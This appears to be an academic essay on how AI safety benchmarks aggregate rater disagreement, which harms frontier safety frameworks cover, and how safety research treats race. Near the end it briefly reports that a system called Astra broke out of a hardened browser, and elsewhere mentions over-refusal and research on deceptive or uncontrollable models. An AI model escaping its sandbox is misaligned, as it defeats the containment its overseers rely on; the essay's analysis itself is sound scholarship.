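Fazelpour and Fleisher make the most careful use of standpoint theory in AI so far. They worry about what they call perspectival homogenization, which happens when part of the development process excludes relevant disagreement or reduces its influence. A majority vote excludes the minority's labels, an average dilutes them, and a dataset published with only the final labels hides the disagreement. They recommend addressing this at each step, because a team that labels data can change its voting rule but can't foresee how another organisation will use the labels in its model.

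Majority voting can hide what only a few raters recognise. Suppose one rater in ten recognises a friendly use of "queer" and the rest call it unsafe. With three raters chosen at random and a majority vote, as in AILuminate, friendly comments will get the right label only about 3% of the time. If one rater in five recognises the use, this rises to about 10%. But even with one in ten, about 27% of friendly comments will have at least one rater who recognises the use, so a team that asked for reasons whenever raters disagreed would soon learn about it.

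Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend collecting reasons along with labels, and letting people with different views see each other's reasons. They warn against simply hiring more raters from a marginalised group, because membership doesn't guarantee a standpoint and a team that has met its quota may become overconfident. They prefer partnerships with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups, though such partners may not speak for everyone in the group. They also accept that disagreement takes time and causes friction, and that some minority opinions aren't worth preserving.

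Much of Fazelpour and Fleisher's argument would hold without standpoint theory. In one of their examples, an evaluator spots a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with a model's output. Her colleagues outvote her, and the team treats her answer as noise. She need not belong to an oppressed group to know this. Fazelpour and Fleisher endorse standpoint theory but note that weaker claims about differences in evidence support a similar argument. They also point out that medical experts disagree when they label clinical data, so disagreement can be informative even when a question has a correct answer. Their paper offers a framework rather than an experiment, so it is not yet known how much a benchmark would improve if its designers followed it.

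Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, tried something similar with 30 crowd workers. The workers judged how fair short texts were, marked the words that had influenced them, and explained which parts of their identity or background seemed relevant. They gave detailed reasons, often expressed uncertainty, and in some cases changed their minds, but some also found the task emotionally exposing. An introduction and two rounds of labelling took 32 minutes on average, which is far too slow for every answer in a large benchmark but might be practical for the answers on which raters disagree.

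The study by Arzberger and colleagues was meant to explore how people reason about their judgments, so it doesn't show that the labels became more accurate. Participants reflected privately for half an hour, which isn't consciousness-raising, because people do that together. In Tilton's terms, the researchers collected perspectives (what people see from their social position) rather than standpoints. They also say Harding treats objectivity itself as an obstruction, but she says this of neutrality and wants objectivity to be stronger.

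*A database to support the evaluation of gender biases in GPT-4o output* (2025) departs further from the theory by treating OpenAI's model GPT-4o as a knower with a standpoint shaped by its design and training data. This is a useful reminder that a model's output reflects how the model was made. But the paper relies only on the situated knowledge thesis, since GPT-4o has not achieved a standpoint by joining with others to resist oppression.

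### Noticing a problem and settling a criterion

Suppose the forum runs the test and everyone agrees that 700 of the 1,000 removed comments were insults and 300 were friendly. The forum still has to decide whether to keep the filter. By the earlier formula, keeping it is worthwhile if leaving up an insult is more than about 0.43 times as bad as removing a friendly comment (300 divided by 700). The woman with the book club can explain what people lose when they can't use their own word for themselves, and the man who remembers the beatings can explain what an insult does. Both help the forum estimate how bad each mistake is, but neither learned the right ratio by being the first to notice a fault.

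The standpoint argument, if it succeeds, gives testers a reason to seek out marginalised people's questions and take them seriously, but it doesn't give those people the authority to settle the criterion. Harding goes somewhat further than attention to their questions, because she wants women to help direct the agendas of political movements, which would include deciding what to investigate. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* does not endorse complete deference on questions of evidence, but leaves open that there may be moral reasons for something closer to it.

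One such reason is that these people, like patients given dangerous medical advice, suffer the consequences of a mistake. A gay user who never noticed anything wrong with the filter therefore has as strong a claim to a say as the woman who did.

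## When groups of raters disagree about what is safe

Even if everyone affected by a safety criterion should have a say in it, someone still has to combine their judgments into a verdict. Benchmark designers do this whenever they ask several raters about the same answer and publish one label. That label serves as the correct answer, and a model whose output doesn't match it loses points.

### How many ratings become one label

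Suppose 180 members of group A and 20 members of group B rate a chatbot's joke about group B. Nine members of A (5%) and 16 members of B (80%) call the joke unsafe.

| Rule for calling the joke unsafe | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all raters object | 25 of 200, or 12.5% | Safe |
| Each group counts equally, and the average is more than half | (5% + 80%) / 2 = 42.5% | Safe |
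| More than half of any one group objects | 80% of B | Unsafe |
| At least a tenth of all raters object | 12.5% | Unsafe |

The ratings are the same in every row, and the designers could not decide which rule to use by learning more about the joke. Equal weighting is a smaller concession to B than it may sound, because with 5% of A objecting, it would change the label only if more than 95% of B objected.

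Most labelling tasks use three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*. If the designers picked three of the 200 raters here at random and took a majority vote, they would label the joke safe about 96% of the time. In 73% of cases, none of the three would be from B.

A split vote is also hard to interpret with so few raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a set of posts with three raters each, and acknowledges that a lone dissenter may have a different idea of hate speech or may have misread the post. It also hypothesizes that majority labels make models overconfident about the posts that divide people, but its evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models.

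### Datasets that keep the disagreement

Aroyo and colleagues built DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) to keep such disagreement visible. They took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and published every rating along with details such as the rater's age, gender and ethnicity. The larger part of DICES has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States. The smaller part has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans. Users can apply each rule in the table above to the data and see which labels change.

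The designers did make one choice about how to combine each rater's answers. Raters of the smaller set answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and one "yes" made that rater's overall verdict on the conversation "unsafe". Aroyo and colleagues also published the separate answers, so other researchers can combine them differently.

In-house safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". The reverse happened in 4%.

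Experts aren't always stricter, though. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 1,000 AI-generated images. Its dataset, DIVE, has ratings from 637 people spread evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Raters trained in safety policy had already judged the images, and had marked as safe many biased ones that the DIVE raters found harmful. Rastogi and colleagues didn't know the policy raters' demographics, so they couldn't tell whether training or background explained the difference.

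The average differences between groups in DIVE were small. The probability that a randomly chosen Black rater gives a higher harm score than a randomly chosen White rater is 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability is 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. Small differences can still change labels. When Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 images that panels of everyone else passed, or about 6% of the 450 images in the bias category.

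For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100, and also measured the raters' values, empathy and politics. These traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%.

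Li and colleagues then had language models predict individual people's ratings. GPT-4.1 was off by about 20 points when given 100 of the person's own ratings, and by about 25 when given the average ratings of the person's demographic group instead.

Both DIVE and PluriHarms use items selected for being borderline, so disagreement is probably less common in an ordinary benchmark. Another follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026), restructures and expands DICES to represent different areas of safety more evenly.

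### How much cultural background explains

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) conducted the broadest study of these disagreements so far, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They looked for safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where the raters came from. Only 8 of 1,062 candidate records qualified, so for most safety datasets nobody can check whether raters from different cultures disagree.

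Saakyan and colleagues assigned raters to cultural zones, such as Latin America or Protestant Europe, by country. The zones come from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, and group countries largely by how traditional or secular their people are and by whether they put security or self-expression first. The researchers then fitted multilevel models, which separate several influences on a rating:

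rating = baseline + demographics + cultural zone + rater + item + error

The rater term represents how strict a person is overall, and the item term represents how bad raters generally find the item. If cultural zone matters beyond age, gender and ethnicity, adding it should improve the model's fit. It did in six of the eight datasets, and chance is unlikely to explain the size of those improvements.

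The effects were mostly small. The table shows how much the unexplained variation between raters fell when the researchers added cultural zone to a model that already included demographics. The last column shows the share of items that only one broad cultural group would call unsafe.

| Dataset | What people rated | Reduction in variation between raters | Items unsafe for one group only |
|---|---|---|---|
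| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in images | 18.5% | Not calculated |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| Severity | Harmful topics | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 2.1% (not significant) | 11.1% (1 of 9 items) |
| CREHate | Toxic posts | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1.1% | Not calculated |
| DIVE | AI-generated images | None | 13.9% |

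The average reduction is about 5%, but CulturalFrames raises it, and the median is under 3%. CulturalFrames is also the hardest to interpret because people from each culture rated a different set of images, so some of its effect may come from the images rather than the raters.

D3 has by far the most ratings. People in its strictest zone (African-Islamic) scored comments about half a point higher on a five-point scale than people in its most lenient zone (Confucian). By the model's estimates, two random people from the same zone typically differ by about 0.7 points in overall strictness, so most of the disagreement is within cultural groups.

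These figures could still understate cultural differences, because the rater term measures only overall strictness. Two cultures could be equally strict on average but object to different things. To check for this, Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four quadrants (traditional or secular, security or self-expression) and searched for items that raters from exactly one quadrant would call unsafe. For example, one comment called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asked how many decades it would take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

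About 10% of items met this definition. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that a team recruiting raters too narrowly could miss a considerable share of unsafe content.

### Whether chance could produce the 10%

For each item, the researchers estimated the probability that most people in one quadrant would call it unsafe, and multiplied this by the probabilities that the other quadrants would not. They counted the item as culturally sensitive if the product was above 0.5. An item could therefore qualify if it was only slightly more likely than not to divide the quadrants this way. The average rate of culturally sensitive items falls to 3.4% with a cut-off of 0.7, and to 0.09% with a cut-off of 0.95.

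A quadrant needed only three raters to be counted. Suppose an item has three raters from each of two quadrants, and all six have the same 30% chance of calling it unsafe. The formula would flag the item about 17% of the time, even though there is no cultural difference between the quadrants. Larger panels make this error rarer, except when opinion is close to evenly split.

Saakyan and colleagues don't report how many items they would have flagged by chance. They could estimate this by shuffling the raters' countries at random, counting again, and repeating this many times. Without this check, many of the 10% could have been flagged by chance. The DIVE results give some reason to suspect this, because DIVE has the highest share of culturally sensitive items, yet cultural zone added nothing to the model for DIVE once demographics were included.

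But chance is unlikely to explain all of it. In DICES-990, the Indian group alone objected to 107 of the flagged items, and the American group alone objected to 23. Random noise should split the items much more evenly between two groups of similar size. The cultural differences are probably real, but 10% is not a reliable estimate of how much unsafe content a narrow team would miss.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) had already used the shuffling test to compare agreement within a group of raters with the group's agreement with everyone else. It divided the first by the second, so a ratio of 1 means no group effect. In the smaller part of DICES, six groups had ratios that differed from 1 at the 5% significance level, but only White men still did after correcting for multiple tests. Their ratio was 1.26, and they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one.

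White men made up only 9 of the 104 raters in that analysis, so a majority vote would have given them little influence, which complicates the dominance claim. Majority voting favours whichever group has the most raters, which may not be the group with the most power in society. To check for dominance, a critic needs to know who the raters were, but most safety datasets don't record this.

Having a language model imitate missing raters would be less expensive than recruiting them from many countries. Saakyan and colleagues tried this with four small models. On D3, the only dataset in the test with raters from all four quadrants, none consistently did better than calling everything unsafe. Because the models were small, the result is only weak evidence about the strongest models now available. But it gives anyone who labels answers with a panel of language models, as MLCommons does, a reason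 to check whose judgments the panel reproduces.

Models were somewhat more useful for finding items to send to human raters. One model reached an F1 score of 0.72 at telling culturally sensitive items from those that every quadrant considered safe, compared with 0.67 for calling every item sensitive.

### Mistakes, unclear instructions and prejudice

Some disagreement between raters isn't worth preserving. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement. Raters may misunderstand the task, interpret vague instructions differently, or hold different values. Better training would help with misunderstandings and clearer wording with vague instructions, but neither would settle a conflict of values.

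To tell these apart, they fitted a short set of rules to each DICES rater's labels and compared it with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had called conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Those labels are mistakes, and a benchmark can correct them without losing anything useful.

In one less clear case, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The instructions didn't cover whether changing the subject was good enough. Anyone rewriting them to cover it would first have to decide whether a chatbot has a duty to correct people. Oesterling and colleagues accept that clarifying a rule often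 requires this kind of value judgment.

Attempts to remove bad raters can also remove unusual opinions. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. This was sensible, but someone who sincerely believes that a chatbot's words are never unsafe would give the same answers as someone who clicks "safe" without reading. The researchers acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from error.

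Experts also disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and careless rating is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

Prejudice is the hardest case, because a prejudiced rater may understand the task perfectly. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite research in which raters' attitudes to racism affected how they labelled racist language. Saakyan and colleagues cite a comment that congratulated Uganda on "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Of 15 raters from secular countries that value self-expression, 11 found it harmful, compared with one of five from secular countries that put security first.

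A rule that an item is unsafe when most raters in any one group object to it would protect gay people from this comment. But the same rule would also remove a picture of two men holding hands if most raters in one quadrant objected to it. The rule protects whoever objects, even if they object out of prejudice. Anyone who wants to discount prejudiced ratings therefore needs a standard for judging prejudice that doesn't come from counting the ratings.

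### Choosing a rule

One option is to publish the whole distribution of ratings and let each user of the benchmark apply their own rule, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities. The distribution has to be broken down by group, because the total would be the same if 12.5% of A and 12.5% of B had objected to the joke, even though the groups would then agree. A reader who sees only the label "safe" can't tell that 80% of B objected, whether or not anyone meant to hide it.

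Collecting enough ratings is the main difficulty. A team would do better to have several members of B rate any item about B than to start with three random raters and add more only when they disagree. The second method could save money, but about two times in three, all three raters would call the joke safe and the team would never learn that it had a problem.

With the distribution published, a developer must still decide whether its chatbot should tell the joke. There is a good case for giving most weight to the group that a mistake would hurt. If the chatbot tells a hurtful joke, B bears nearly all of the harm, whereas if it withholds a harmless one, A loses only a joke. Members of B may also notice something in the joke that others miss, according to the standpoint argument.

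This option is less attractive as a general rule because it is often unclear who is most affected, and a designer who responds by protecting every group will get many false alarms. Suppose 20 groups of ten people rate an item, and everyone has the same 30% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one group will have six or more objectors is about 62%. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, but in their method an added rule can only make the policy stricter, by classifying more answers as unsafe.

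A group's majority may not represent all its members either, since four of the 20 people in B did not object to the joke. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that objects could lead to censorship or models that refuse too many requests. They would rather adjust a model to the place where people use it. That could work for a joke told to one user, but not for an insult that the user then posts about people in another country.

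Some questions call for a single standard. Polling 200 people is the wrong way to set a medicine's maximum dose, and protection from child sexual exploitation shouldn't depend on who joined a panel. A fixed standard also lets developers know in advance what counts as a failure. But for the joke, whoever writes the standard has to decide whose reaction matters, and leaving that to experts won't reliably make the standard stricter or more lenient. Experts were stricter than the crowd in DICES but more lenient about biased images in DIVE.

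A benchmark can use different rules for different items. The most defensible approach is probably to apply a fixed standard to factual questions and the most serious harms, give extra weight to the affected group when an item is about that group, and settle the rest by majority vote, publishing the breakdown by group in every case. The designers would still have to choose which groups to count. Anyone who wanted a chatbot's answers to be equally acceptable to different political camps would face the same choice. Age, ethnicity and country are easy to record, but in PluriHarms a rater's experience of online abuse was among the strongest predictors of higher harm ratings, and few benchmark designers would think to ask about it.

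## Which harms count as safety risks

A benchmark's designers decide which harms belong in a safety test before they recruit any raters, so the raters can disagree only about the harms the designers chose.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety engineers in older industries first explicitly define the outcomes they want to prevent, which they call losses. They then look for ways the whole system could produce a loss, even if every part works as designed. One of the paper's examples is a US program for allocating care to high-risk patients. Its developers used patients' health-care costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. This counts as an accident if the list of losses includes unequal care, but not if it includes only crashes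 and data leaks.

Suppose a country of 100 million people can afford to test AI systems for only one of two dangers over the next five years. The first is an AI-assisted attack on the water supply, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would kill a million people. The second is hospital software that is certain to cause 400 avoidable deaths in a minority group of 200,000.

| What the country compares | Attack | Hospital software | Test first |
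|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1,000 | 400 | Attack |
| Worst case | 1 million deaths | 400 deaths | Attack |
| Chance that anyone dies | 0.1% | 100% | Hospital software |
| Risk to each person in the most exposed group | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 | Hospital software |

Better forecasts could change the result in the first row. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 10,000, its expected deaths would fall to 100 and that row would favour testing the software. But forecasts can't determine whether total deaths matter more than the danger to the people most at risk.

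Experts who list AI safety risks don't always explain how they chose them. The International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for governments, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts bias as a malfunction. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticizes the report for not discussing whether its list is complete or how the experts agreed on it.

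### What frontier safety frameworks cover

AI developers use a shorter list in their frontier safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers that had such a framework by March 2025. According to Silva and Serena Oduro, the frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI systems. Most set no threshold for discrimination. If a developer found that its model worked much worse for Black users than for others, a typical framework would not require it to act.

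OpenAI's framework excludes discrimination without mentioning it, because it requires that a harm be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Racial discrimination in hiring predates AI, and courts can order compensation for it. A hiring tool could therefore treat millions of people unfairly without meeting the framework's conditions.

Developers could start from a wider list of risks. A sample framework from METR (2025) begins with a review of risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, and its examples include the concentration of power and threats to freedom of expression.

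Silva and Oduro report two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere, and the companies' own documents mostly support this. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists "at-scale discrimination" as one of four hazards that NVIDIA associates with frontier models, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and manipulation, and names two public benchmarks for biased language. NVIDIA requires ethics committee approval for every model in its highest risk category, which includes all frontier models, whether or not anyone suspects discrimination. Silva and Oduro are therefore not quite right that discrimination leads to the mandatory review. NVIDIA said that it wasn't developing any frontier models at the time.

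Being on NVIDIA's list doesn't guarantee a hazard much weight. NVIDIA scores each one from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

A permanent harm that happens instantly gets 2 + 2 = 4 for the middle term, while one that builds up gradually gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. If they are otherwise alike, the gradual harm scores about 38% lower. Discrimination in lending or hiring often builds up gradually, though it may regain some points for being hard to detect. The formula has no term for the number of people harmed.

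Cohere (2025), which sells AI to businesses, gives four examples of possible harms in its framework. The first is a model that summarises CVs in a way that leads to discriminatory hiring, which Cohere rates high in both likelihood and severity. It rates malware as at least as severe but unlikely, because businesses usually control what their staff may do with company tools. Cohere also counts it as a potential harm if a model refuses to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones.

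Cohere said when it published the framework that it focuses on its customers' practical problems rather than "speculative risks". Those customers may break the law if they discriminate, so Cohere has a commercial reason to put discrimination first. The exception is therefore weak evidence that marginalised people influenced the list.

Developers state the scope of their frameworks openly, which counts against the concealment claim. People can still misread the scope of a test. For example, Simkin and colleagues write that AILuminate assesses fairness, although MLCommons left bias out of that benchmark.

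### Race in six years of safety research

Silva and Oduro asked whether researchers draw the same line as the frameworks. Following Wynter's account of Man as white and wealthy, they suspected that harm to Black people would count as "bias" and not as a safety problem. They derived three expectations from this and stated in advance what would contradict each.

They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language technology and three AI ethics. A language model classified each paper as ethics, safety, reliability or other. A related model with a longer prompt then kept only the papers that had ethics or safety as a main goal. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, including 254 that focused on race.

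| Expectation | What would have contradicted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research on racial harm stays away from the conferences where safety research appears | Race-focused papers increasing at technical conferences alongside safety papers | 55% of race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all papers |
| Safety researchers rely on measurements of models | Safety papers using studies of people, deployed systems or audits about as often as ethics papers | Safety papers used each of these about 1% of the time or less, compared with 5–10% for ethics papers |
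| Researchers describe racial harm as bias, not as a safety problem | Papers describing racial harm in safety terms | 3 of 254 did so |

Safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, 6 of them only as a feature of a dataset, and none names Black communities. About 40 would have done so at the rate found in ethics papers.

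Catastrophe is almost as rare a topic as race in these safety papers. Only 28 papers (1.3%) are mainly about deceptive models, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or ways of controlling a model that can't be trusted. Most of the others are about explaining how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave better. The true share of work on catastrophes is probably higher, since the study leaves out preprints and industry reports. Even so, the published field doesn't seem to have dropped discrimination in order to study catastrophes.

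### How much of the gap comes from the coding

Each paper could belong to only one class, and the definition of ethics already included discrimination. A paper on racist chatbot answers therefore went to ethics unless it treated them mainly as a safety problem in advanced models, for example by testing a safeguard. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the separation is "partly true by construction". They chose a narrow definition of safety because it is the one that makes companies act. They say their argument rests on three measures that they consider independent of the class labels.

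How often safety papers mention race depends on how papers are labelled. If a rule moves papers about racism out of the safety class, the remaining safety papers will rarely mention race. The most informative cases are 91 safety papers on harm and trustworthiness, a category that Silva and Oduro defined to include biased outputs. None of the 91 discusses race more than incidentally, but about five would if they did so at the same rate as ethics papers.

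The second measure is the vocabulary that race-focused papers use for racial harm. The model had access to each paper's class when it coded the vocabulary, which may have influenced its answers. It is also hard to write about racial discrimination without words like "bias" and "fairness", which are typical of ethics papers. Race-focused researchers chose these words themselves, so the result doesn't show that safety researchers excluded them. Several papers, however, report that detoxification, toxicity classifiers or alignment training harm speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of safety measures, yet the papers present them as ethics issues.

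Only the third measure, where race-focused papers appear, is free of the problem. They make up about 8% of papers at the ethics conferences, 0.6% at the language conferences and 0.06% at the machine-learning conferences. This difference may mean that machine-learning researchers of all kinds seldom write about race. Two of the 2,182 safety papers (0.09%) focus on race, which is similar to the rate at the machine-learning conferences.

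Silva and Oduro also report that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people, compared with 78% of ethics papers. However, they told the model not to count catastrophic risk on its own, so a paper on stopping chatbots from helping to start a pandemic could count as not mentioning harm to people.

They suggest that company frameworks narrow research by deciding which evaluations get built. The timing offers little support for this so far. METR traces the first such framework to September 2023, but the share of safety papers that mentioned harm to people was about as low in 2020–22 (10.6%) as in 2023–25 (11.3%).

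A recount with a wider definition of safety would show how much the narrow one matters. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, classified papers from many of the same conferences and counted more kinds of work as safety. Of the papers Roytburg and Miller classified as safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27% as safety and about 10% as ethics. That 10% may include some research on racial harm.

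### Oppression without an oppressor

Silva and Oduro think that safety researchers mistake one group's interests for those of humanity. Branford and Kraft bring a similar charge against benchmarks, based on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression. For Young, oppression occurs when normal social processes keep some groups from developing and expressing themselves, even if nobody intends it. She identified five "faces" of oppression. Branford and Kraft set violence aside and find the other four in benchmarking:

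- Exploitation: one group's work mostly benefits another. Researchers everywhere compete to raise benchmark scores, but rich companies are best placed to profit from the improvements.
- Marginalisation: some people can't take part. Researchers without expensive computers, or those who study less common languages, get little recognition.
- Powerlessness: people take part but have no say over the terms. Users have to trust scores that they can't check.
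- Cultural imperialism: a dominant group's outlook passes for everyone's, and other outlooks look like deviations from it.

Cultural imperialism is most directly relevant to the list of harms. If it affected the list, designers would see their own concerns as dangers to humanity and other people's as special interests.

Branford and Kraft's evidence about authorship comes mainly from a 2025 study in which Kraft and other colleagues examined 20 question-answering datasets. Several had a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places, and elite Western institutions had created most of the popular datasets. Branford and Kraft add a plausible account of how this affects AI systems. If 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are about Africa, a developer that corrects all of its system's answers about Africa raises the score by at most two percentage points, so it has little reason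 to pay for better data.

This supports the charge fairly well for tests of general knowledge but much less for safety tests. Knowing that a benchmark comes from an elite Western institution doesn't reveal which harms its authors care about. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for example, worked at MIT and Microsoft when they showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

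AILuminate is a better example for Branford and Kraft's purpose, because its grades are presented without the American norms behind them, which makes a local standard look universal. It is less clear how much this matters, since average differences in safety ratings between cultures are mostly small. A direct test would be to ask teams in Lagos, São Paulo and San Francisco to list harms independently. If the lists were very similar, it would be hard to argue that the choice of harms is cultural imperialism.

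Branford and Kraft expect most benchmark designers to be well-meaning, but they don't accept good intentions as a defence against the charge of injustice. They call the injustice avoidable because powerful organisations could change the system but haven't. NVIDIA and Cohere both include discrimination in their frameworks, which gives this claim some support.

### The case for putting catastrophes first

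People can give catastrophes priority and still think discrimination is important. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that other issues "cease to even matter" once everyone is extinct. This is true, but it justifies testing for extinction risks only if extinction is reasonably likely and the tests would make it less likely.

Another argument is that catastrophes would harm marginalised people too. Pandemics and long power cuts usually do the most damage to people with little money and poor health care. A test that stops a model from helping to make a virus therefore protects Black communities, even if the testers never mention them.

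Silva and Oduro could accept this and still object. In their view, safety researchers worry about catastrophes that would also affect wealthy white people and neglect harms that wouldn't. They conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias "is therefore not drawn by severity". But they didn't measure the severity of any harm, so their data can't support that conclusion.

If severity explains the list, developers should include a severe harm that falls only on people without power, whereas they should leave it out if power explains the list. OpenAI's definition counts thousands of deaths anywhere in the world, which fits the severity explanation. Its conditions about novelty and remedies fit the power explanation slightly better, because they exclude many of the slow, familiar harms that marginalised people already suffer. But someone who cared only about preventing deaths might also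 choose those conditions, to concentrate on dangers that existing laws and institutions don't yet handle.

The best reason to test for catastrophic risks before releasing an AI system is that the harm can't be undone. A company can correct a biased hiring tool after the first complaints and compensate the people it rejected, but nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. This is a difference of degree, since other harms can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies because a program underestimated her needs.

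Kroll and colleagues reject talk of risk from "hypothetical future inventions" because it draws attention away from how accidents happen in real systems. Their objection is reasonable when applied to some predictions of extinction, but not to tests for hacking, now that Astra has broken out of a hardened browser.

### What 272 experts considered most severe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, catastrophic, meant harm such as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy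 worldwide.

Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and competition between developers tied for the highest average severity. The next table shows how likely the experts thought a catastrophe would be if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Within the usual scope of frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | Yes |
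| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Yes |
| Environmental harm | 12% | No |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | No |
| Concentration of power | 11% | No |
| AI systems pursuing the wrong goals | 9% | Yes |
| Competition between developers | 7% | No |

These answers support the frameworks' attention to weapons and hacking, but not limiting the frameworks to those risks. Three of the five risks above 10% fall outside the usual scope. The experts put all 24 risks at 5% or more, including unfair discrimination and systems that work worse for some groups.

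But the 5% figure is weak evidence about discrimination. Someone with no idea of the answer might divide the points evenly, giving each level 20%. If a quarter of the experts did this and the rest ruled out a catastrophe, the average would still be 5%. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so weapons specialists rated the risks from weapons and may have been unusually worried about them.

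The scale also contains value judgments. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial losses, unequal treatment and damage to democratic norms. Putting these on one scale meant deciding how much voter suppression is as bad as a given number of deaths. Saeri and colleagues admit that their levels may not match across areas. After a pilot, they also raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The higher figure is common in research on global catastrophes, but raising the threshold removed losses people were already suffering from the top level.

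A different panel might have answered differently. About 79% of the experts who gave a region came from Europe or North America, and only 2 of the 211 came from Africa. The experts judged users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but the study treated these people as two broad categories, so it can't show whether the experts expected marginalised groups to suffer more than others.

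### Separate fields or a division of labour

Safety and ethics researchers may have divided the work between them, since stopping a model from designing a virus and finding out why it misjudges job applicants take different skills. Leaving discrimination out of safety research therefore may not imply approval of it. Fire inspectors don't check restaurants for racial discrimination either, and nobody concludes that they approve of it.

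Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints that keep AI safety and AI ethics research apart. Critics of safety research say that it takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Critics of ethics research say that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Silva and Oduro's figures give the first complaint little support, at least for published papers. Ethics research grew alongside safety research, from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and kept a fairly stable share of all papers. Funding and political attention may have shifted more.

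Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship at twelve conferences to see how separate the fields are. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with about half if two groups of similar size paired at random. Just 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the fields. But about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both fields, so many know something of the other field's work.

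We can't tell from co-authorship whether the separation does harm. Specialists often write with other specialists, and a division of labour can work well if someone combines the results and each side has the power to act on what it finds. For example, a fire inspector can close a restaurant, and a court can punish it for discrimination. In AI, a dangerous result on a hacking test can delay a model's release under the developer's framework, but discrimination law usually applies later, to the employer or hospital that uses the model, and often only after someone has been harmed.

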